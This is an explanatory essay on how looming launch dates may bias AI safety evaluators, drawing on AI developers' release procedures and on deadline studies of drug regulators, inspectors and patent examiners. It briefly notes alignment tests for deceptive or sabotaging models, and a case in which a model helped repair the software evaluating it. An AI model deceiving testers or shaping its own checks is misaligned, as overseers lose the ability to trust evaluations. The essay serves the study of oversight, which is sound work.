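# How imminent launch dates distort the judgments of AI safety evaluators

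## How an AI model is cleared for release and where judgment enters

Companies that develop large AI models test them for danger before releasing them. Evaluators inside or outside the company try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or works against them. Some results are clear, but many require someone to decide what they mean, whether to tell anyone, and whether they justify delaying a product. These decisions often fall close to the launch date because the final version of a model exists only at the end of training. If a close launch date changes how people decide, companies will release some models that the same people would have held back a month earlier.

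### From training to a decision

Developers differ in their procedures, so it helps to follow one case. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that the company released in February 2026, contains a step-by-step account of the decision. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and the reasons for releasing it.)

Anthropic began testing before training ended, using several of the saved versions of the model that engineers call snapshots. Some had gone through safety training. Others were "helpful-only" snapshots, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because an evaluator learns little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it won't discuss them. The last snapshot was the release candidate. Different snapshots did best in different areas, and Anthropic compiled the scores from all of them for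 its capability assessment. This is the cautious choice, but it means the most worrying score may come from a version nobody intends to release, which gives anyone who wants to discount that score a ready argument.

Evaluators ask two questions about these snapshots. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model *could* give substantial help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. An alignment assessment examines whether it *tends* to deceive, sabotage or otherwise act against its developers' and users' intentions. For Opus 4.6, the alignment assessment included automated audits of thousands of transcripts, a review of training data and reports from staff who had tried the model in their work. Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own tests. The access window, the period in which an external evaluator can test a model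 before release, can be short. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* that Anthropic now released models a month or two apart and gave outside testers only days.

The company's response to the results depends on its capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which it has promised stronger safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of Anthropic's safety policy matched each level of capability with a set of safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. The thresholds at issue for Opus 4.6 included one for the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic and another concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A judgment that a model has not reached a threshold is called a rule-out,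 and it allows the developer to release the model under existing safeguards. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model stay at a lower safety level if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so someone had to judge how far was sufficient.

Three specialist teams (Bio, Cyber and a new one named Takeoff Intel) tested Opus 4.6 and summarised their findings in a capabilities report. A separate internal group, Alignment Stress Testing, reviewed the report and criticised it. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy. Meanwhile, more evidence kept arriving, including results from uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic consulted outside experts on the final results, Takeoff Intel issued a last version of the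 report, and the stress testers commented again. The two officers then made the decision.

The stress testers' job in this arrangement was to criticise, and they did not make the decision. The material also gets shorter at every handover. An evaluator has read the transcripts, while an executive may have read only a report about them.

Anthropic has since changed its documents more than the roles of the people involved. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the fullest analysis appears in a risk report every three to six months, and a system card still accompanies each release. Internal experts draft the risk report, and colleagues look for its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

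At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, according to the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and a board committee can demand a delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy site that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had on other occasions asked for more data before its final review.

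A model may also need clearance before internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise covers a review before staff can use a model. A team waiting for a new internal tool also has a date in mind, though nobody outside the company will hear of it.

### Why so many results are ambiguous

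Evaluators can't test whether a model would help with a biological attack by carrying one out, so they use proxy tasks that any model capable of helping ought to manage. A model that fails these tasks very probably can't help with a real attack. Passing them removes that reassurance but may not show that the model can help. OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that some of its tests can help rule out a capability threshold, but that a high score on them doesn't establish that the model has reached it. The company also treats the capabilities it finds in one round of testing as a lower bound, because better tools may bring out more.

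Test results can leave evaluators a lot of room for judgment. Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 hacking tasks and decides beforehand that a score below 60 per cent will mean the model hasn't reached the capability threshold. A helpful-only snapshot of the model solves 31 tasks, or 62 per cent. With 50 tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so the model's underlying success rate could easily be 55 or 69 per cent.

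Then an evaluator reads the logs. In four of the successes, the model had found the answer in a file left on the test machine by mistake. If those four don't count as successes, the score is 27 out of 50, or 54 per cent, and the model is under the line. But in six of the failures, the model was making good progress when the time limit stopped it. If all six would have succeeded with more time, and the four doubtful successes count, the score is 37 out of 50, or 74 per cent. A clean rerun takes five days, so it can't be finished before the launch, which is in four days.

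Neither correction is dishonest. An evaluator who looks only for spurious successes will rule out the danger, while one who looks only for spurious failures will not. The data don't settle how hard to look for each kind of flaw or when to stop. A result like this is a warning sign, meaning a test result or observation that may indicate danger but also has an innocent explanation.

Anthropic had to use judgment to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed its capability threshold for AI research. It had planned to rule this out straightforwardly if the model scored below certain levels on benchmark tasks, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached those levels. The company ruled it out anyway, mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed that the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future tooling, but some thought it would already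 be close with sufficiently powerful tooling. On one automated test, an experimental set-up had more than doubled the standard set-up's score. The evidence on biological weapons was more reassuring. People in an expert trial got slightly less help from Opus 4.6 than from its predecessor and still made critical errors, though Anthropic called that rule-out less clear than it would like.

The decision may well have been right. Mowshowitz thought so, though he argued in a companion post, *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the process behind it was breaking down. But the decision had come to depend on people's impressions of a model they were about to ship, rather than on a number chosen in advance.

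Later models have not made these judgments easier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model that the company described in September 2026, reports on specialists' attempts to get dangerous help from the model. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 out of 4, meaning that it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches. In another test, of automated influence campaigns, a version without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are fair, but simulated targets weaken the test whatever the score, and a reader would want to know whether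 anyone would have raised the point had the score been low.

When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, a developer can honestly either assume that it has or keep testing. The first option requires safeguards. OpenAI has at times treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out, and Anthropic did much the same with the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The second option takes time, which is what developers have least of before a launch. OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, then gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had.

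### Four steps at which a warning sign can be lost

A warning sign delays a release only if someone notices it, takes it seriously and reports it, and someone with authority then acts on it.

A warning sign may go unnoticed, perhaps because no test covers the behaviour or nobody has time to read the transcript in which it occurs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Before any public release, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model. Shortcuts in testing can also hide warning signs. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested that same model.

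An evaluator may also notice a warning sign and judge it harmless. This step is the hardest to study because the judgment is often correct. Test machines have bugs, models behave oddly for harmless reasons, and an evaluator who treated every oddity as a danger would never clear a model. The evaluator errs by accepting an innocent explanation on weaker evidence than they would require for an alarming one, and researchers can seldom tell from a single case whether this has happened.

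An evaluator may also be worried and not say so, or say it so mildly that nobody notices. There is almost no public record of this, as one would expect, since a concern that nobody raised leaves no document. Anthropic has a channel for staff to report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish. But a private doubt about whether 62 per cent really means 54 is not a breach, and it is less obvious where an evaluator should take it.

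Finally, the evaluator may report the sign, but the decision maker may not act on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, a news article from September 2026, describes a known weakness of putting all risk work in one central team, where warnings can be filed without anyone acting on them. The delays that Kolter's committee requested are evidence that warnings aren't always ignored.

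Modest losses at each step add up. If a sign that deserved action had a 90 per cent chance of getting through each step, and the steps were independent, its chance of getting through all four would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. About a third of such signs would lead to no action, without anyone having behaved very badly. Assuming independence probably understates the loss, since an evaluator who expects the executives to ignore a report has less reason to write one.

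The four failures need different remedies, although they look alike from outside. In each case, the company releases a model and a fault comes to light afterwards. An extra week of testing may help evaluators notice more, but it won't stop a chief executive who has read the report and decided to release the model anyway. A channel for anonymous complaints is no use to an evaluator who sincerely believes the result was a bug. So a study showing that people under deadlines overlook faults and a study showing that they keep quiet about them are evidence about different problems, even when both problems lead to the same accident.

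### What counts as a launch date

A launch date may be one that the company has already announced to customers and reporters, in which case it has to explain any delay. It may be an internal target, which managers can move with less embarrassment, although other teams may have planned around it. Or it may be the day a rival is expected to release something, which nobody at the company can move and which may be based only on rumour.

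Competitors are a formal consideration in Anthropic's policy. The company says that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe, and it no longer commits to unilaterally meeting its full recommendations for the industry. If a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. An evaluator at such a company can't treat competition as a purely commercial matter.

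A close launch date can make a company more cautious rather than careless. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the company tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". The safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and they triggered on average in under 5 per cent of sessions. The company lacked the time to make the filters precise, so it made them too strict. Developers can do this with a filter on dangerous questions, but it is harder to see an equivalent for a model that may be deceiving its testers.

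The AI industry's own documents cannot show how often launch dates change evaluators' judgments, or in which direction, because developers publish their conclusions but much less of the argument that came before them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from fields such as medicine, aviation, spaceflight, auditing and drug regulation, where researchers have compared decisions made near a deadline with decisions made far from one, or have run experiments. Like AI evaluators, people in those fields weigh unclear evidence against a date that somebody senior cares about. But they usually have a longer record of past failures to learn from, and what they inspect changes less from year to year.

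## How deadlines change the verdicts of reviewers and inspectors

A deadline leaves a reviewer less time to gather evidence. It also makes objecting more disruptive, because an objection that would have added a week of work in May means a missed launch in June. These two pressures can push a verdict in opposite directions, so it helps to separate them before turning to drug reviewers, food inspectors and patent examiners. Signal detection theory separates them with a little algebra. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s to describe how people pick out faint signals, such as an aircraft on a noisy radar screen.

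### Less evidence and a higher price for delay

Suppose an evaluator combines all of a model's test results into one number, x, with higher numbers more alarming. Safe models' scores form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and dangerous models' scores form a bell curve of the same width around a higher value, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The distance between the two centres is the tests' sensitivity, or how well they separate dangerous models from safe ones. If d′ is 0, the tests are worthless. If it is 2, they are useful, but the curves still overlap, and an evaluator who drew a line halfway between the centres would misclassify 16 per cent of each group.

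The evaluator also needs an alarm criterion, which is how strong a warning sign must be before they raise it. Here it is a value of x. Raising the alarm makes sense when the chance that the model is dangerous, times the cost of missing the danger, exceeds the chance that it is safe, times the cost of a false alarm. Let p be the probability of danger before any testing, and let C be the cost of each kind of error. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is then

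x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β = [(1 − p)/p] × [C(false alarm)/C(miss)].

The term d′/2 is the halfway line. The other term moves the line up or down according to how common danger is and how much each error costs. (The formula comes from comparing the heights of the two curves. At a score of x, the dangerous curve is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the safe one, and the evaluator should object whenever that ratio exceeds β.)

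Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and missing a dangerous one is 20 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Then β is 9 × 1/20, or 0.45. With a full set of tests and a d′ of 2, the evaluator should object to any score above 0.60. Out of 1,000 models, the evaluator would catch 92 of the 100 dangerous ones and delay 247 of the 900 safe ones. Nearly three in four alarms would be false, yet this policy would still do the least expected harm, which a manager who has seen several false alarms may find hard to believe.

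Now suppose that a launch date halves the number of tests. If the tests are independent and equally informative, d′ shrinks by a factor of √2, to 1.41. The best criterion falls to 0.14, and the evaluator flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and 44 per cent of safe ones. So an evaluator with less evidence should object more often here, because a miss is so bad. But if the date also makes a false alarm five times as bad, the best criterion rises to 1.28, and the evaluator flags only 55 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones.

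| Tests | Cost of a false alarm, relative to a miss | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 1/20 | 92% | 27% |
| Half | 1/20 | 90% | 44% |
| Full set | 1/4 | 72% | 8% |
| Half | 1/4 | 55% | 10% |

Greater losses from delay cause most of the misses. Out of 100 dangerous models, the evaluator misses 8 with a full set of tests, 10 with half the tests, and 45 with half the tests and greater losses from delay.

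Losing tests also lowers the catch rate far more once the penalty for delay has risen, from 72 per cent to 55, compared with a fall from 92 to 90 when the penalty was low. Having fewer tests reduces d′, which makes the term ln(β)/d′ larger in magnitude, so the evidence counts for less and the evaluator falls back on what they would have done without any. That means objecting when β is below 1 and letting the model through when it is above 1, as it is in the table's last two rows.

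All this assumes that the evaluator can move the criterion. A developer that has fixed a cut-off in advance, like the 60 per cent line in the earlier hacking example, may keep it even if it has time to run only half the tasks. In the worked example, an evaluator who kept the old cut-off on the raw score would catch 84 per cent of dangerous models instead of 90.

A higher criterion for objecting is a distortion if the extra harm from a delay falls on the evaluator or the company (an angry executive, a wasted advertising budget) while the harm from a missed problem falls mostly on other people. If a delay really would do five times as much harm to everyone affected, the evaluator is right to object less often.

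### Hurried judgment in the laboratory

The algebra describes someone who has less evidence but reads it correctly. Hurried people may also read it less well. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund tested this in three experiments, reported in *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Lay-Inferences* (1983). In one, participants received favourable and unfavourable information about a job applicant, in one order or the other, and predicted how well the applicant would do. The other two measured how much people relied on an ethnic stereotype when judging someone's work, and how close their numerical estimates stayed to a starting figure. People relied more on the early information, the stereotype and the starting figure when they were under time pressure, and less when they had more reason to worry about being wrong.

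These experiments suggest that hurried evaluators will tend to keep their first explanation, not that they will be lenient. An evaluator who began by fearing the worst would presumably keep fearing it. But in a team that has cleared its last several models and whose test machines often break, the first explanation is likely to be a bug.

Experiments on professional auditors come closer to an evaluator's work. In *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance* (1990), Linda McDaniel gave auditors the same tasks with more or less time. Those with less time got through more work per hour but were less accurate. Robert Braun (2000) had auditors record errors in a company's accounts. Some features of the errors hinted at fraud but were easy to overlook. Auditors under more time pressure recorded the errors about as well as the others but paid less attention to the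 hints. If evaluators behave similarly, a rushed team will still complete its list of benchmarks and produce much the same system card, but it will miss the odd remark in a transcript that no benchmark covers.

Time pressure can also improve a judgment. People tend to draw weaker conclusions from relevant evidence when it is mixed with irrelevant details. Steven Glover found in a 1997 experiment that auditors under time pressure did this less, apparently because they ignored more of the irrelevant details. An AI safety evaluator with an extra month might collect many mildly reassuring but irrelevant facts about a model, and so take an alarming result less seriously.

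The auditors worked on invented cases, so no client lost money if they raised a concern. They also didn't have to give a superior bad news, which is hard in its own right. We can therefore learn much more from the experiments about how people handle evidence in a hurry than about what they do when objecting has serious consequences. The better evidence on how the consequences of delay affect judgment comes from people doing their real jobs.

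### Drug approvals and the review clock

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. It had no deadlines for these decisions in the two decades before 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Under the act, drug companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and the agency would aim to finish nine in ten reviews on time. The limit was 12 months for a standard drug, cut to 10 in 1997, and six months for a "priority" drug that improves substantially on existing treatments. When the law passed, critics said it made the agency too dependent on drug companies for money, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

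In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals by the FDA between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely a drug was to be approved if it hadn't been already. Priority drugs subject to a deadline were about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before there were deadlines, the rate was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month and moved to the tenth when Congress shortened the limit, which is hard to explain medically.

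To see whether the bunching affected safety, they studied 337 drugs from the deadline era, comparing those the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. The near-deadline drugs had 3.27 times the odds of later needing a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also drew more safety alerts, but there was no clear excess of discontinued dosage forms. These estimates adjust for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, the company's experience and the year. They are very imprecise because few drugs have such problems. The standard errors imply a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

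Carpenter and colleagues offer an explanation that involves both halves of the signal detection model. A missed deadline is easy to see and quickly penalized, while the harm from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years to emerge, so a deadline gives reviewers a reason not to object. They also suspect that deadlines squeeze the end of the review, when the agency consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. FDA staff complained of this in a 2003 survey by government inspectors. Drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs without a deadline. The rate may have been lower still in the last two months before the deadline, but that difference was significant in only one of two analyses. If the label is the weak point, some of these drugs may have deserved approval with better instructions for use. The equivalent for an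 AI developer would be releasing the right model with safeguards that nobody had time to check.

### The dispute over the drug data

The FDA had been contesting this work since 2008, when Carpenter published an earlier version, covering 313 drugs, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of those approved near their deadlines, 14 per cent had severe safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation at the agency, replied that it would not approve a drug that wasn't ready and that the deadlines were only guidelines. Carpenter cautioned that nobody could say of any single drug that two more months would have made the difference.

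The FDA then published its own figures for 314 drugs, 88 of which it classed as deadline approvals. Of those 88, 5.7 per cent were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 2.7 per cent of the others. New boxed warnings were added to 11.4 per cent of the deadline approvals and 8.4 per cent of the others. Both differences are in the direction Carpenter reported, but could be due to chance (p = 0.19 for withdrawals and p = 0.395 for warnings). Only 11 drugs were withdrawn, five of them deadline approvals. If two of those five had been in the other group, the withdrawal rates would be almost equal.

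The five drugs include Vioxx, a painkiller that left the market in 2004. According to the dates in the FDA's list, the agency approved all five no more than three days before its review deadline. But it also approved many harmless drugs just as close to their deadlines.

Carpenter conceded some errors and said the FDA's records had errors too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates were 15 per cent for the 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent for the other 226. The FDA's lists, counting an entry with both a warning and a withdrawal only once, also give 15 per cent for the near-deadline group (13 of 88), but 10 per cent for the rest (23 of 226). The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about the comparison group. Seven of the FDA's 23 are antidepressants and antipsychotics, whose makers had to add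 warnings that applied to a whole class of drugs. Such warnings are weak evidence of how carefully reviewers examined a particular drug.

Three FDA economists, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, published a formal rebuttal of the 2012 article, *Time Enough for Safety*. They object that the article omits obvious confounding variables and that its data contain clear errors. After they corrected the data and added plausible confounders, the link between deadlines and later safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The economists worked for the agency whose decisions were in question, but they also had access to its records.

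Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), a group of five that included all three economists, returned to the question in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. Using an internal FDA database of 219 drugs, they found no association between the timing of a review and later boxed warnings or withdrawals. Priority drugs, however, were 3.51 times as likely to receive a later boxed warning. Priority status could therefore produce a spurious deadline effect if priority drugs also tend to win approval just before the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for priority status, so it can't fully explain their result. Schick, Miller and colleagues concluded that reviewers probably could not have predicted these problems from the data they had. If so, extra weeks of review would not have helped. Nor would extra time help evaluators of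 an AI model with a dangerous tendency that no existing test can reveal.

Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 novel drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third of them had a safety event after approval, HealthDay (2017) reported. Such events were nearly twice as frequent (a ratio of 1.90) for approvals close to the review deadline, but less than half as frequent (0.46) when the review had taken under 200 days. This suggests that speed alone is not harmful. The fastest reviews probably had the best results because reviewers get through the easy cases quickly.

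The main weakness of the whole comparison is that a drug still under review in the final week may be there because something about it was troubling, and it might have caused trouble later however long the reviewers took. Statistical controls can adjust only for recorded differences. Comparing periods avoids this problem, but the 1992 law also paid for more reviewers, which makes the effect of its deadlines hard to isolate. Hass, Lutter and colleagues (2006), in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant change in the rate of boxed warnings after the law.

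The bunching of approvals is well established. The extra safety problems are plausible, and more of the estimates support them than not, but the size of the effect is unknown. Even more than 300 drugs and a national system for reporting side effects did not provide enough evidence to settle the question. No AI developer has a record that long, and no comparable system traces later harms back to the week a model was approved.

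### Deadlines that exist only on the calendar

The statutory clock starts when a company submits its application, so it runs out on a different date for each drug. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) looks instead for dates that matter only because people like to finish outstanding work before them. It uses approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea going back to 1980. December had 15 per cent of the year's approvals in the United States and 21 per cent elsewhere, compared with about 8 per cent if approvals were spread evenly across the months. The foreign figures are less reliable because they come from a commercial database that sometimes records a drug's launch instead of its approval. American approvals also rose by about 45 per cent in the last ten days of a month.

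No regulator in the study had a formal quota for the end of the calendar year. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so a reviewer trying to improve the official numbers would have hurried then. Holidays are an even better check. Approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before the Lunar New Year only in the three Asian countries.

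After allowing for disease and year, the December drugs had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both American and European data. The American estimate is on the edge of statistical significance, and the evidence for the European one is stronger. Drugs approved at the end of a month also had more reports, by a similar margin in the American data and a smaller one in the European data. In the American data, each December drug had about 10 per cent more reports when December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher.

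Cohen and colleagues adjusted for the size of each drug's market in the United States, because a popular drug can collect more reports of adverse effects than a dangerous one that few people take. The result held. They also tested whether regulators leave their hardest cases until the end of the year. The December drugs were no more novel than others, in their chemistry or in how they acted on the body, and had not spent longer under review. Companies might have timed their weakest applications to reach regulators at their busiest, so the researchers also used submission dates to work out which American drugs were due for a decision in December. Those drugs had no more adverse effects than others. Only the drugs actually approved in December did, which is much easier to explain by haste than by a difference in what companies submitted.

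Some hidden difficulty that novelty and market size don't capture could still explain the pattern, but it would have to vary with the American calendar in America. These checks go further than any in the debate over the statutory deadlines.

Haste alone doesn't obviously explain why regulators approve more drugs in December, since a quick rejection would also finish the review. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators get credit for the number of drugs they approve, and that companies and patients protest at once when they refuse one. The harm from a bad approval appears later and may never be traced back to it. In terms of the model, objecting has worse consequences for the regulator at the end of the year. But the data contain no dates for rejections, so those may have surged in December too.

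They are also cautious about concluding that the haste did harm overall. They estimate that it led to between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year in America and Europe, assuming that rushed reviews caused the extra reported deaths. They have no comparable estimate of how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, or from getting one that a stricter review would have blocked. If regulators are too cautious for most of the year, a laxer December could leave patients better off, but it would be an arbitrary way to correct the excess caution because a drug's risks don't depend on the month.

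The same caveat applies to AI models, with some differences. A developer can withdraw or modify a model within hours, so some mistakes do less harm than they would with drugs. But it can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, or undo an attack. A few weeks without a slightly better chatbot is also a smaller loss than a few weeks without a cancer drug, so it is harder to argue that a rushed approval does more good than harm, unless the new model is safer than the one it replaces.

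### When the cases stay the same

Food inspections offer a comparison in which the thing being judged has less opportunity to change. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) analysed thousands of inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Inspectors cited about 4 per cent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5 per cent fewer again when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. The end of an inspector's shift doesn't make a kitchen cleaner, but inspectors could leave the easier visits until last, which would also reduce the number of violations they cite late in the day.

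An inspector's wish to go home, unlike tiredness, resembles the pressure of a deadline, because every violation recorded near the end of the day takes time to write up. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* gives the working paper's estimate that inspectors might cite 9.9 per cent more violations if these effects of the daily schedule disappeared. The stakes for the inspector were small, since no launch had been announced and being thorough only meant getting home later.

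The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, also describes an influence in the opposite direction. After visiting a business with a poor record, inspectors were stricter and cited more violations at the next one. An evaluator who has recently dealt with an alarming model may likewise be harder on its successor, whether or not a launch date is near.

Patent examiners let researchers study a shortage of time without a looming deadline. They decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough to deserve a patent, and they spend an average of 19 hours on each application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. The US patent office cuts the time allowed by 10 to 15 per cent with each promotion, and examiners in the top pay grade get about half as long as those in the bottom one. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’*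 (2019) reports that, across 1.4 million applications, examiners in a senior grade, GS-14, had a grant rate 29 per cent higher than those in GS-7.

Comparing senior patent examiners with junior ones is weak evidence that shorter time allowances lead to more grants, because the two groups differ in other ways. Experience may make examiners more generous, or the strict ones may leave. Written Description, a blog on patent law, raised this point in a 2014 discussion of the research, citing earlier work in which more experienced examiners granted more patents. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) tracks the same examiners through their promotions, which removes the objection about who stays in the job. It also helps separate the effect of time from that of experience, since experience grows gradually while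 the time allowance drops on a particular day. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. Some doubt remains because a promotion may change more than the hours, such as how closely a supervisor checks the work.

Patent examiners also show how thin evidence can lead to leniency, even when delay has not become more harmful. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who finds no ground for refusing it in the time available must grant it. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would lower the patent office's grant rate by 19 percentage points. Drug law instead requires the company to show that its product is safe and effective, yet approvals still surged before the deadlines.

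An AI developer could resemble either institution. Losing testing time should cause more delays if the developer won't release a model until evaluators have shown that it falls below a capability threshold, but it will lead to more releases if the developer goes ahead unless somebody demonstrates a danger, even if the evaluators don't care about the launch date.

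## Whether people report bad news when the date is near

The figures on drugs, kitchens and patents show what reviewers decided, but not what they noticed and never mentioned. An evaluator who finds a result alarming still has to tell someone, often a person who was hoping for the opposite answer. In one experiment on software projects, people who felt that time was short were slightly more willing to report a defect, although one would expect reporting to get harder as a launch approaches and bad news becomes less welcome.

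### The mum effect

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect, after the phrase "keeping mum". Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the term in 1970. They designed an experiment to test whether people hold back news simply because it is bad. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they tried to control for how the recipient had treated the messenger, any working relationship between the two, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering the message. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good. *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects* (Park, 2007) reports that Tesser and Rosen later reviewed the research and found the same reluctance across many settings and kinds of message. They thought that messengers might be protecting themselves, sparing the recipient or following a social norm.

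An evaluator who fears for their job may speak up if the company protects them, but protection won't do much for one who can't bear to upset a colleague after months of work on the launch. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes an experiment in which 309 people had good or bad news for someone who contacted them in person, by text message or by email. They were more reluctant to share bad news than good, and the channel made no difference. The results fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a worry about how they themselves would look.

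The reluctance can appear even when the messenger will never meet the recipient. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes an experiment in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Except in Madrid, finders returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important. Unlike the finders, evaluators usually have a career at stake and a relationship to protect, and their bad news is important almost by definition.

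### From noticing to reporting

Researchers who study software projects became interested in the mum effect because some projects fail even though people working on them know what is wrong. Park gives the example of the CONFIRM project, where several team members apparently knew about technical problems but didn't tell senior management in time.

These researchers explain such silences with a model that Dozier and Miceli adapted in 1985 from work on bystanders in emergencies. In this model, a person notices a problem, then judges whether anyone ought to report it and whether the responsibility is theirs. The more responsible they feel, the more willing they are to report. They can stop at any step, for instance by thinking that management should hear about the problem but assuming that a colleague will report it.

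Evaluators may not feel responsible for reporting bad news, even though it is part of their job. Park cites earlier research in which information systems auditors, whom companies employ as watchdogs, were often reluctant to report bad news about a project.

Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested the model in an experiment about a failing project. They varied how much harm would follow if the participant said nothing and how much wrongdoing the participant had seen. They also asked separately about reporting inside and outside the organisation. According to Park, their model explained 24 per cent of the variation in people's willingness to report, which is respectable for an experiment of this kind but leaves most of the variation unexplained. They did not vary the time remaining before delivery.

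### One month or twelve

*Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* (Park, Im and Keil, 2008) examines how time affects the reporting of bad news. Park's dissertation contains an earlier version of the study with the full scenario and figures. The researchers recruited 192 undergraduates and kept 159, excluding those who didn't finish the questionnaire or failed a check that they understood the scenario. On average, the students were about 23 and had nearly three years' work experience.

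Each student imagined working on a system called CAPS, made of two software modules, and discovering major defects in one of them. Half read that the customer would receive the system in one month, and that the team had to fix the defects soon or deliver late. The other half read that delivery was 12 months away, with no urgency and little risk of delay. The researchers also varied who was at fault. In some versions an outside supplier had written the faulty module, and in others the student was responsible for it. In every version, students read that they could lose their job if they reported the problem, the project ran late and the delay turned out to be their fault.

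Students who felt more urgency were more likely to think that someone should report the defects and that the duty was theirs. These beliefs were associated with greater willingness to report. Urgency had no significant effect on willingness apart from this indirect effect through beliefs.

The indirect effect is small. Park gives a standardised coefficient for each link in the chain, which is the number of standard deviations by which one variable changes when the one before it rises by one standard deviation. Multiplying along each route gives the effect of urgency on willingness:

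(0.22 × 0.61 × 0.49) + (0.12 × 0.49) ≈ 0.12.

The first product follows the path from urgency to the belief that "someone should report this", then to "I should", then to willingness to report. The second skips the first belief. The one-month and 12-month groups differ by roughly one standard deviation of urgency, so the nearer date would raise willingness by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. The same calculation for being able to blame the supplier gives 0.26, about twice as much.

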